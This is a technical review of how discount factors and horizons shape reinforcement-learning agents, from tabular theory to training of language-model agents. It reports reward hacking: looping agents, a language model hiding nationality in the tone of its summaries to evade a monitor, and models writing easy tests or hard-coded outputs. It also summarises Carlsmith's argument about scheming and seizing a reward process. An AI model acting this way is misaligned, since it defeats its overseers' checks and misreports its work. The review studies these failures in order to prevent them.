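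The threat can last forever because the agent never deviates from the policy. A single unpunished deviation would refute it, but while the agent obeys, the normal world and the punishing one produce the same observations, so their relative probabilities don't change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to other sets of environments by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted copy that punishes deviation.

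The proof uses a prior built to fit the policy, and Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural. The proof shows that optimal planning can't protect an agent from a bad enough prior, but it doesn't show that real agents are likely to have one.

#### Does a longer horizon loosen the hold?

If the policy gives the same reward at every step, the horizon makes no difference. The possible loss and gain both last forever, so a higher γ increases them by the same factor. The policy's rescaled value is its reward per step, so γ doesn't affect whether it is above or below ε.

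A longer horizon can make a bad policy harder to escape when rewards are uneven. For example, if a policy earns 1 on every third step and 0 otherwise, its rescaled value just after a reward is γ²/(1+γ+γ²), which is 0.03 at γ = 0.2 and 0.30 at γ = 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the theorem implies that the agent with γ = 0.9 will keep following the policy, while the agent with γ = 0.2 may expect to lose little by deviating.

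Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. But with a constant horizon of one step, AIXI learns to predict the sequence. The threat then doesn't deter it, presumably because it loses nothing by abandoning a prediction it expects to be wrong.

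A longer horizon weakens a bad policy's hold on the agent if the policy's rewards are high at first but low later. A policy that earns 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing has a rescaled value of 0.65 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.096 at γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.1, the second value is below the threshold, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the more patient agent will keep following the policy.

### When caution is correct

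Sometimes trying a new option really can lead to disaster. Consider again the option that pays 1 forever with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, but suppose the agent can't always go straight back to its known option. The table gives the highest payoff s from the known option at which trying the new one is still worthwhile.

| γ | Return at the next step | Return after 100 steps | No return |
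|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Patience makes exploration more attractive only if the agent can recover from a bad outcome well within its effective horizon. If it can never return, it should try the option only when s is below 0.1, however patient it is. Above that threshold, it is right to stay with a known reward of 0.5, even if the other option would have yielded 1.

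A wisely cautious agent and a dogmatic one can therefore behave identically and collect the same data. Forced exploration would tell them apart, but it could also do permanent damage. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to AIXI's planning. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever its prior. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation, so an agent can meet it by entering an inescapable trap where even the best policy earns very little.

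Leike and Hutter also mention a class of problems in which planning is enough for the value of the agent's policy to converge to the best possible. The agent must always be able to get from any state to any other, and its effective horizon must grow without limit as it gets older. A constant γ doesn't meet the second condition, but weighting the reward at step t by 1/(t(t+1)) does. With this weighting, half of the remaining weight at step 100 lies beyond step 200, and at step 1,000, half lies beyond step 2,000. An option that wasn't worth testing early on can therefore become worth testing later.

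### Planning experiments with different discount factors

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, varied γ in experiments with agents that give up reward to gather information before they commit to a decision. They compared a planner that considers only reward with one that also receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. In the Diagnosis task, the agent must identify one of four conditions using two kinds of test, each 80% accurate. The reward is −1 for each test, +10 for a correct diagnosis and −50 for a wrong one. In the Bandit task, the agent can inspect four options before it picks one, with a reward of −0.5 for each inspection. The best option gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1.

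The table shows how often each planner made the right final choice, over 500 episodes per setting.

| γ | Diagnosis, reward only | Diagnosis, with bonus | Bandit, reward only | Bandit, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 88.0% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.95 | 88.2% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 90.2% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| 1.00 | 89.6% | 97.4% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The bonus clearly helped only at γ = 0.99 and above. In the Bandit task at γ = 0.95, both planners inspected about twice before choosing. At γ = 0.99, the planner with the bonus inspected about five times, while the planner without it inspected only 2.4 times. In a third task, which offered only one way to gather information, the two planners performed almost equally well at every γ.

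Cooper and Velasquez suggest that discounting made the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations needed. That can't be the whole explanation, because γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps and the agents needed far fewer observations. The reward lost by waiting probably matters too. Delaying a reward of 10 by one step lowers its discounted value by 0.5 at γ = 0.95, as much as an inspection does, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

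Raising γ alone did little for the reward-only planner because it looked only three steps ahead in Diagnosis and two in Bandit, too few to capture the benefit of a longer series of tests. The problem was worse when Cooper and Velasquez hid a target in a grid of 64 cells, where one noisy scan barely narrows down the location. Looking two steps ahead, the planner found the target in 2.5% of episodes with reward alone and 66.5% with the bonus. A patient agent therefore also needs either to plan far enough ahead to account for the value of information or to be rewarded directly for gathering it.

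These agents knew exactly how their environments worked and made decisions within single episodes, so the experiments don't test whether patience helps an agent unlearn a bad policy during training. But the planners differed in the same way as the agents in the two-state world. Patience helps an agent escape only if the agent considers the value of learning when it chooses. A higher γ gives a greedy value learner no reason to leave home, but it makes an agent that considers what it might learn willing to leave for a smaller chance of finding something better.

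## When is the bad policy the best one for the reward, and how does the horizon decide it?

A patient agent is good at finding higher rewards, which is a problem when the wrong behavior earns the most reward. More training then only makes the agent follow the bad policy more reliably. Whether the bad policy earns the most reward can depend on the horizon.

### A loop against a prize

Suppose an agent can either finish its task, which gives a single reward of 20 and ends the episode, or go round a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The loop has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), which is also the effective horizon, so the two options are equal at γ = 0.95. Above that value, finishing the task is the worse policy under the agent's own objective, and enough further training will teach the agent to loop.

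Lowering γ makes finishing the better choice only if the prize is close, as the last column of the table shows.

| γ | Loop forever | Prize now | Prize five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 11.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 19.0 |

With a delay of five steps, the prize is better only when γ is between about 0.70 and 0.93. With a delay of seven steps or more, the loop is better at every γ. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to loop. Without discounting, an agent that can tell how much time is left does best by looping until the last step and then taking the prize.

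OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop, which an agent learned in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The game gives no direct reward for progress around the course, so a lower γ alone would probably not have given the agent a reason to finish.

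### Paying for progress

Designers can also create a loop by rewarding progress towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent waits in a starting state until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state. From there it can reach a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the start. The true reward for being in the intermediate state is −1 per step, but the designer sets it to M/20 because the state leads to the goal. If the wait at the start is long enough, the policy with the highest average reward under the designer's scheme stays in the intermediate state forever, even though no policy is worse by the true reward.

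Van Roy's result concerns the long-run average, which corresponds to γ close to 1. A shorter horizon can avoid the problem. With M = 20 and an average wait of 100 steps, staying in the intermediate state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while repeatedly going on to the goal is worth about 41. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 and going on is worth about 20. Going on is the better choice until γ reaches a value just below 0.96.

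A reward learned from people can have the same flaw. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward fitted to human choices between short clips of play, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. According to Van Roy, people choose partly by what they expect to happen next, so the fitted reward is high when the agent is somewhere promising.

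### Can a lower discount factor deter looping?

Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) suggest in *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* that a bad policy might earn the most reward. They trained agents to trace nerve fibers through brain scans. At each step, an agent earns a reward of up to 1 for moving in line with the local fibers and with its own previous step. A track should end where the white matter, which contains the fibers, meets the grey matter. Ending there also ends the rewards, so an agent may earn more by turning round inside the white matter and continuing.

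Turning lowers the reward for a while because the agent's steps no longer line up with the fibers. Théberge and colleagues suggest that with a low γ, this temporary loss could be enough to stop the agent from turning. For example, suppose an agent is five steps from the end of a fiber, and turning would mean ten steps at half the reward, then the full reward from then on. Going straight earns more discounted reward only if γ is below about 0.84.

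This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't test whether γ changed how often agents looped. Their search for good settings mostly selected γ values between 0.5 and 0.85, lower than the more usual 0.9 to 0.99. This fits the hypothesis, because the search ranked agents by how many of their tracks connected the right regions, not by reward. But a lower γ also makes values easier to estimate, which could explain the choice too. In an earlier study, the group had linked a higher γ to more correct connections, although they tried no values below 0.85.

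Adding a bonus of 10 for reaching grey matter increased the share of correct connections on two datasets, but the tracks covered less of the true fibers. A bonus of 100 made the agents worse, possibly because such a sudden reward disrupted their value estimates.

### MONA

Lowering γ makes an agent ignore good long-term plans along with bad ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) to keep some of the good ones. MONA trains the agent as if every step were the last, which amounts to setting γ to 0. An overseer, either a person or another model, adds a reward for how useful each action seems for the future.

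In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update for an action depends on all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA it depends only on

immediate reward + approval

so a later payoff can't reinforce the earlier step that made it possible. To implement this, the researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply a normal policy-gradient update.

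In the loop example, an agent with γ = 0 would never walk the five unrewarded steps to the prize, because it earns a reward of 1 for each step round the loop. It would take those five steps if the overseer gave an approval of 2 for each one.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where the agent must combine at least two actions to earn the undeserved reward. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the hack, but must not approve of the steps that prepare for it more than honest work. The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, perfect training produces a policy that earns at least as much measured reward as the expert.

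#### Two tests with a language model

Farquhar and colleagues first compared the methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, in tasks with only two steps. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first.

In the coding task, the model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, and another model rates whether they are valid and correct. It then writes a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. The rating counts only a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so an ordinary learner gains by writing correct but very easy tests. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve.

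Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs were worse and did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the other task, the model summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predict the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. The model earns 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

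MONA reached a reward of about 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded it, although both kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 out of 1. To find out how ordinary training earned more, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality covertly through its tone. Given identical finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one, and then rejected the English applicant.

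#### Varying the horizon

Camera Dropbox is a 4×4 grid where an agent pushes two boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

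Farquhar and colleagues used tables of values to compute policies for agents that optimized between 1 and 50 steps ahead. They based approval on the values of a policy that pushes in one box. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized only one step ahead behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, first from the positions where this took the fewest steps.

When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task, but medium horizons still worked. In a 2025 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, David Lindner, one of the researchers, described the safe range as fairly wide, something like 5 to 15 steps. Longer horizons were also safe in a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera.

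Discounting could have a similar effect. Suppose blocking the camera delays the first box by four steps, and the second box takes another six. Ignoring the small cost per step, the hack is worth more than the intended behavior only if γ⁴ + γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a γ of about 0.90 or more. Unlike a fixed cutoff, discounting reduces the weight of later rewards without removing it completely.

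The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, and ordinary PPO learned to hack in two of three runs. The third never learned the hack and earned much less, so by the reward it was trained on, its policy was the bad one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analyzed the released data and found that ordinary PPO ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA ended with 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behavior.

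All these comparisons mainly concern which policy an agent learns. The ordinary learners hacked because hacking earned the most reward, so more training on the same reward would not have corrected them. Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure how long an agent takes to leave a policy that is worse by the agent's own objective.

One experiment comes closer to that question. It used MONA to train a PPO agent whose starting policy always hacked. The agent learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as one starting from scratch. But the experiment also replaced the objective, so it tests whether hacking persists after the reward is repaired, and it did so only in a very small environment.

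### Where MONA can fail

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model can write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened and that a penalty on long programs limited it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than those spread over several steps. The designer therefore has to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge.

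Filan also questioned why MONA prevented the easy tests. If easy and thorough tests earn the same approval, nothing in the method favors the thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the rating model probably scored thorough tests higher, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. Lindner expects human overseers to have a similar bias, because preparations for a hack tend to look odd. Without such a bias, the result depends on what the agent tends to do before training.

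#### Approval that depends on outcomes

How the overseer forms the approval matters even more. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of a model made the decision from each summary, and they used the result as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the tone. A prediction market used as overseer could fail in the same way, since traders might notice that a summary will lead to a high reward without anyone asking why. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards that has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

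Filan pointed out that the most dangerous overseer is one with partial foresight, who correctly predicts that an action will lead to a good-looking result but misses the bad way in which the agent will achieve it. An overseer who can't foresee the result has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees exactly how the agent will achieve it can reject the action. Lindner accepted this but considered partial foresight less likely than either alternative.

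A practical overseer would probably have to learn what to approve of. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacking behavior. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to hack, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

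#### Good plans that look bad

MONA also gives up plans that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubted that this example shows much of a loss, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Judging a move is easier than inventing it, so a strong overseer with time to think might have approved it. Filan suggested retraining a Go program with a good amateur's judgment as the approval signal, to measure how far the program could surpass the amateur.

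There is no general proof that an agent with a shorter horizon is safer or less capable. Lindner described a choice between two paths, one with rewards of roughly 1, −10 and 100, and the other with rewards of roughly −1, 10 and −100. An agent that optimizes one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that optimizes two steps ahead takes the second and ends with −91, while one that considers all three steps correctly takes the first. In the same way, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack if that step looks good for other reasons.

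Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' hacks. They built their tasks to make hacking likely, and Lindner said realistic tests were the most important work still to do. Lindner also noted that training a chatbot on human ratings of single responses already works much like MONA, because each response is optimized separately. The two approaches differ once a model acts over many steps and its reward depends on the final result.

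## Over what horizon are language-model agents trained, and which tabular results carry over?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. An episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit.

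A language-model agent that uses tools might write a command, read the output and write another command. Each such exchange is a turn. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that could count as one action: a token, the model's whole response in a turn, or the entire interaction. If a task takes 50 turns and the model writes 200 tokens in each, the agent takes 10,000 actions by the first definition, 50 by the second and one by the third. The agent's behavior is the same in all three cases, so the number of steps depends partly on how an action is defined.

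The reward usually comes only at the end. A program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and gives 1 or 0 for the whole attempt.

### How GRPO works

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in 2024. The model first attempts the same task several times, for example 16, and a checker scores each attempt. GRPO then compares each score R with the rest of the group:

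advantage = (R − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Finally, it makes every token the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative, and limits how far each update can go. It skips text returned by tools.

Suppose 2 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. Every token gets the advantage of its whole attempt, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets 2.65 and a correct step in a failed attempt gets −0.38. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts this shared advantage with methods that calculate a separate one for each turn. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

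GRPO never estimates how promising a half-finished attempt is. Other methods, such as PPO, train a second network, called a critic, to do this. According to Yang and colleagues, policy-gradient methods without a critic dominate current practice. But *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods that use a critic and proposes another.

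### Discount factors in current use

Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1. The sum of rewards stays finite because episodes have a maximum length. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO effectively fixes γ at 1 when it treats a whole interaction as one action, because there is no later step to discount. The next attempt at a task normally starts afresh, and its reward doesn't count towards the current one. The agent's horizon is therefore one episode, with all rewards in it weighted equally.

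A γ that works well in a video game would be far too low if it applied to every token. At γ = 0.99, a reward after 10,000 tokens keeps about 2 × 10^−44 of its value, and a correct answer that was 1,000 tokens shorter would count about 23,000 times as much. François-Lavet and colleagues gradually raised γ while training on Atari games. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this is impractical for language models because a γ below 1 would suppress the reward at the end of a response, which is often the only one, and changing γ would keep shifting the scale of the rewards.

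Discounting once per turn is much milder, but it can still reduce performance. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent carries out requests such as changing alarms. Their method gives rewards during the task as well as at the end. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The 3-point gain is close to the variation between runs, but the other two gains are larger than that variation.

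Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a penalty on longer attempts, which is a familiar problem when γ is too low. At γ = 0.95, a 10-turn attempt with a 54% chance of success is worth as much as a 20-turn attempt with a 90% chance. With this γ, the two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than those of models trained with GRPO, and the losses were concentrated on medium and hard tasks.

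#### Exceptions below 1

The best-documented exception is Kevin-32B, which *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel scores 0 if it is wrong, and 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation if it is correct. Over four turns, the model writes a kernel, sees the test results and tries to improve it. The reward for each turn is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns, with γ = 0.4.

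For example, suppose the first kernel fails, the second matches the standard speed and the third is twice as fast, so their scores are 0, 1.3 and 2.3. If the attempt stopped there, the first turn would still earn 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89, because it led to better kernels. GRPO then compares all 64 turns from 16 parallel attempts at the same task.

Baronio and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8, but when they added up the later scores, the model trained with γ = 0.4 improved more over eight turns of testing. An effective horizon of less than two turns was enough here, presumably because every turn gets its own score, so training doesn't depend on a distant reward.

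Looking ahead even a few turns did help. Baronio and colleagues also trained a model to write each kernel in a single turn, and its reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps. They suggest that the model produced safe, correct kernels instead of riskier, faster ones, and that nearly correct kernels earned no reward. When they trained a model over four turns, its reward kept rising. In tests with eight turns, both models solved 82% of tasks, but the multi-turn model's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, while the single-turn model's averaged 0.85 times. The single-turn model's plateau resembles a persistent bad policy, but the runs were too short to tell whether it would eventually have improved.

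Discounting can also teach an agent to be efficient. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the range each time and needs about 5.6 guesses. With γ = 1, slow and fast solutions earn the same, as in Sutton and Barto's maze. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns and its strategy moved closer to binary search.

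*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the horizon beyond one attempt. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task and writes notes after each failure to use in the next attempt. Rewards from later attempts count towards earlier actions, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. Actions in a failed first attempt can therefore earn credit for uncovering something useful, much as a patient agent in a bandit tries an uncertain option to learn about it. On the puzzle games Sokoban and MineSweeper and a simulated web shop, success rates were 11, 14 and 19 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same number of attempts per update.

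### Which tabular mechanisms carry over?

Whether a tabular result applies to language-model agents depends mainly on what the learner has to estimate. The table covers the case with no discounting within an episode (γ = 1) and no credit passed between attempts.

| Mechanism | What it needs | GRPO | PPO with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values fade slowly | Bootstrapped value estimates | No | Possibly |
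| The highest noisy estimate misleads | A maximum over action values | No | No |
| Long plans overfit a poor model | Planning with a learned model | No | No |
| Gradients vanish in long chains | Rare success and a late reward | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling leads to early commitment | Learning only from the agent's own attempts | Yes | Yes |
| Patience makes exploration worthwhile | Credit for what the agent learns | Within an episode | Within an episode |
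| A bad policy earns the most | A flawed reward | Yes | Yes |

#### Slow values

GRPO compares the actual results of attempts and keeps no value estimates, so the slow fading of wrong values has no counterpart in it.

A critic could bring the problem back. In the one-state world, each update multiplied the error by 1 − α(1−γ). At γ = 1 this factor is 1, so a wrong estimate would never fade. But language-model episodes end, and the final reward corrects the last estimate, which can then correct the one before it. Corrections take longer to reach an action when more estimates lie between it and the reward, so treating each turn as one action speeds them up. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes a critic that does this. In a search agent that Ren and colleagues examined, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within an attempt, so a turn-level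 critic would still capture most of that variation.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well a PPO critic judges early actions. They took agents partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, played each one out repeatedly, and compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the actual results. The critic's rankings were better than chance near the end of a task but close to chance far from it. They attribute the poor rankings to sparse rewards and too few attempts to learn from. They didn't vary γ or test whether old errors persisted, so the result shows that distance from the end makes a critic unreliable, but not that the cause is slow correction of errors, as in the tabular case.

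#### Faint gradients and early commitment

Gradients can vanish even without a value function, so a language model that almost never completes a task can face the same problem as the agent in Agarwal and colleagues' long chain. The model usually has an advantage over that agent because its earlier training on text makes sensible actions likely from the start, and this can determine whether it learns. When Baronio and colleagues started from a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, it began to hack the reward and failed to learn, while the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded often enough for training to work.

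Commitment through sampling can also occur without a critic. GRPO's group average makes it less likely by acting like a value baseline, but a rare success still has a strong effect. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, and every token in it becomes more likely, even if a better strategy is available. If the model later stops trying alternatives, it is stuck with that strategy. How soon this happens depends partly on how quickly the model's attempts lose variety during training, which is called entropy collapse.

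#### The other mechanisms

PPO and GRPO don't take the maximum over noisy action values, so they avoid the overestimation that Thrun and Schwartz calculated for Q-learning. Language-model agents are nearly always trained by updating the policy from fresh attempts, without planning in a learned model, so the benefits of a short planning horizon don't transfer directly. A low γ might still help by reducing noise from later turns, which could be part of why γ = 0.4 worked well for Kevin-32B.

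Weighting later rewards heavily can still encourage exploration within an attempt. With γ = 1, reading a file before editing it doesn't lower an agent's return, as long as the agent doesn't run out of turns. But ordinary training gives the agent no credit for learning something that only helps in the next attempt. Giving later rewards full weight also reinforces the early steps of a multi-step reward hack. MONA prevents this by not using later rewards to train earlier steps.

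### How length starves the learner

Suppose a task has multiple steps, the agent gets each one right independently with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The table shows how often an attempt succeeds and how often all 16 attempts in a group fail.

| Steps | Success, 95% per step | All 16 fail | Success, 99% per step | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | under 0.1% | 90% | under 0.1% |
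| 50 | 7.7% | 28% | 61% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.59% | 91% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 99.9% | 13% | 10% |

When an agent is 95% reliable per step, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 200 means GRPO learns from only about one group in 1,800 instead of most groups. Lowering γ wouldn't help, because discounting can't turn a failure into a success. Raising reliability to 99% per step would help a lot, since 90% of groups would then contain at least one success even at 200 steps. Easier tasks in the same training run can provide that improvement if they use the same skills.

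When every attempt in a group fails, the policy doesn't change, so the agent's chance of success doesn't fall. If nothing else changed, the agent would eventually succeed and start to learn. The standstill is therefore a case of slow correction, although each success takes about 28,500 attempts on average. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so actual success rates may fall more slowly with length than in the table.

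A one-step task with a 0.0035% chance of success would produce just as many groups without a signal as the 200-step task. In this calculation, length increases the number of such groups by making success rare. An experiment in which longer tasks are also harder in other ways therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from length.

When some attempts succeed, length causes a second problem, because more steps share the same advantage. The same correct action then gets positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another, depending on what happens later. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores such as heating food. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions they compared received opposite credit in different attempts, even when taken from the same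 state.

### Rewarding partial progress

If the reward comes too rarely, one remedy is to reward parts of the task. Wang and colleagues reward milestones, such as picking up the right object, which they detect from changes in the game. The actions leading up to a milestone share its reward, discounted at γ = 0.95 so that the actions closest to the milestone get more. The method compares these actions only with actions from other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure has less influence on the credit for an early success. It also keeps GRPO's usual comparison of final results.

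Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks by the number of steps in the shortest solution. The trained models in the table had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4o was not trained on the game.

| Method | Up to 4 steps | 5 to 7 steps | More than 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompting only | 71.4% | 33.7% | 49.8% |
| GRPO | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| Milestones | 96.8% | 87.0% | 92.9% |

GRPO did much worse on the longest tasks, while the milestone method solved almost all of them. The share of attempts that contributed to learning rose from 23.7% to 82.0%. Much of that increase came from attempts that reached at least one milestone but failed the task, which made up 39% to 47% of attempts under GRPO.

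The fall from 76.7% to 53.5% can't be attributed to length alone, because the groups also differ in the kind of task. GPT-4o scored lowest on the middle group, so difficulty doesn't simply rise with the number of steps. The longest group seems to consist of a single kind of chore, moving two objects instead of one. Liu, Kai and colleagues report that chore separately, and their figures for GPT-4o, GRPO and several other methods are identical to those for the longest group here. The improvement from milestones is real in either case.

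#### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) separated the two more carefully by building tasks from subproblems of the same kind. In one task, the model has to solve several arithmetic puzzles, each time using four given numbers to reach a target number. In another, it applies a series of operations to a matrix, where each result depends on the one before. Adding subproblems makes the task longer without changing the type of step.

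They also calculated the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. If reward comes only at the end and each of n subproblems succeeds with probability p once reached, the ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.95, the ratio is about 47 times smaller at 200 subproblems than at 50. Averaging more attempts reduces noise only with the square root of their number, so the learner would need about 2,200 times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal.

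Progressive point matching makes this loss much smaller. It breaks a reference solution into intermediate results and rewards each segment of an attempt for the new results it reaches. Under certain conditions, the signal-to-noise ratio falls no faster than 1/log n, and when the subproblems are independent it can grow with √n. In the experiments, the number of attempts GRPO needed grew exponentially with the number of subproblems. Progressive point matching learned faster, and its advantage grew with length. It also improved a model on hard mathematics problems where training on final answers alone made no progress.

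Rewarding intermediate results could create a new bad policy that collects those rewards without finishing the task. Fu and colleagues prevent this by giving full credit for all earlier results once the agent reaches the goal, even if it took a different route. An attempt then earns the maximum total reward only if it reaches the goal. They proved that the best policies are the same as under the final reward alone, provided some policy can reach the goal with certainty. The method requires a reference solution for every task.

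#### Progress that a program can check

ProCredit, a method from Ma and colleagues, runs a task's final checks after every turn, so it doesn't need a reference solution. Suppose a user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off. An agent that only reads the list of alarms passes none of the three checks, while one that moves the first alarm and switches off one other passes two. GRPO gives both a score of 0. ProCredit rewards each turn for the change in the share of checks passed, and a success always scores higher than a failure.

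Among the groups in which every attempt failed, some attempts made more progress than others in 54.9% of groups for the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model. GRPO would have learned nothing from any of these groups. On AppWorld's standard test, ProCredit completed more tasks than GRPO at all three model sizes: 71.5% versus 66.3%, 78.2% versus 72.8%, and 78.7% versus 75.0%.

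Ma and colleagues also tried adding an attempt's final progress to its score while still giving every turn the same advantage. The results weren't consistently better than GRPO's, so the gain came mainly from crediting progress to the turns that made it. This suggests that shared credit was a large part of the problem on these tasks.

What counts as progress still matters. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels that merely compiled or ran, the model learned to produce kernels that compiled but computed wrong results.

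### Do longer episodes create longer-term aims?

Longer episodes have also raised the concern that a model rewarded for results a month later might develop goals about results years later, which it was never rewarded for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

Carlsmith first argues that if an episode lasts a month, no update can depend on what happens afterward. A model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of the distant future will earn less, so training will tend to remove that behavior. The same is true whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year.

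Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such aims somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at predicting distant consequences, and it may develop habits of attention and planning that would also serve longer-term aims. Carlsmith calls part of this intuition very hazy. A model that cares only about reward within a long episode could also be dangerous, because it would have a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if doing so would bring it more reward before the episode ended.

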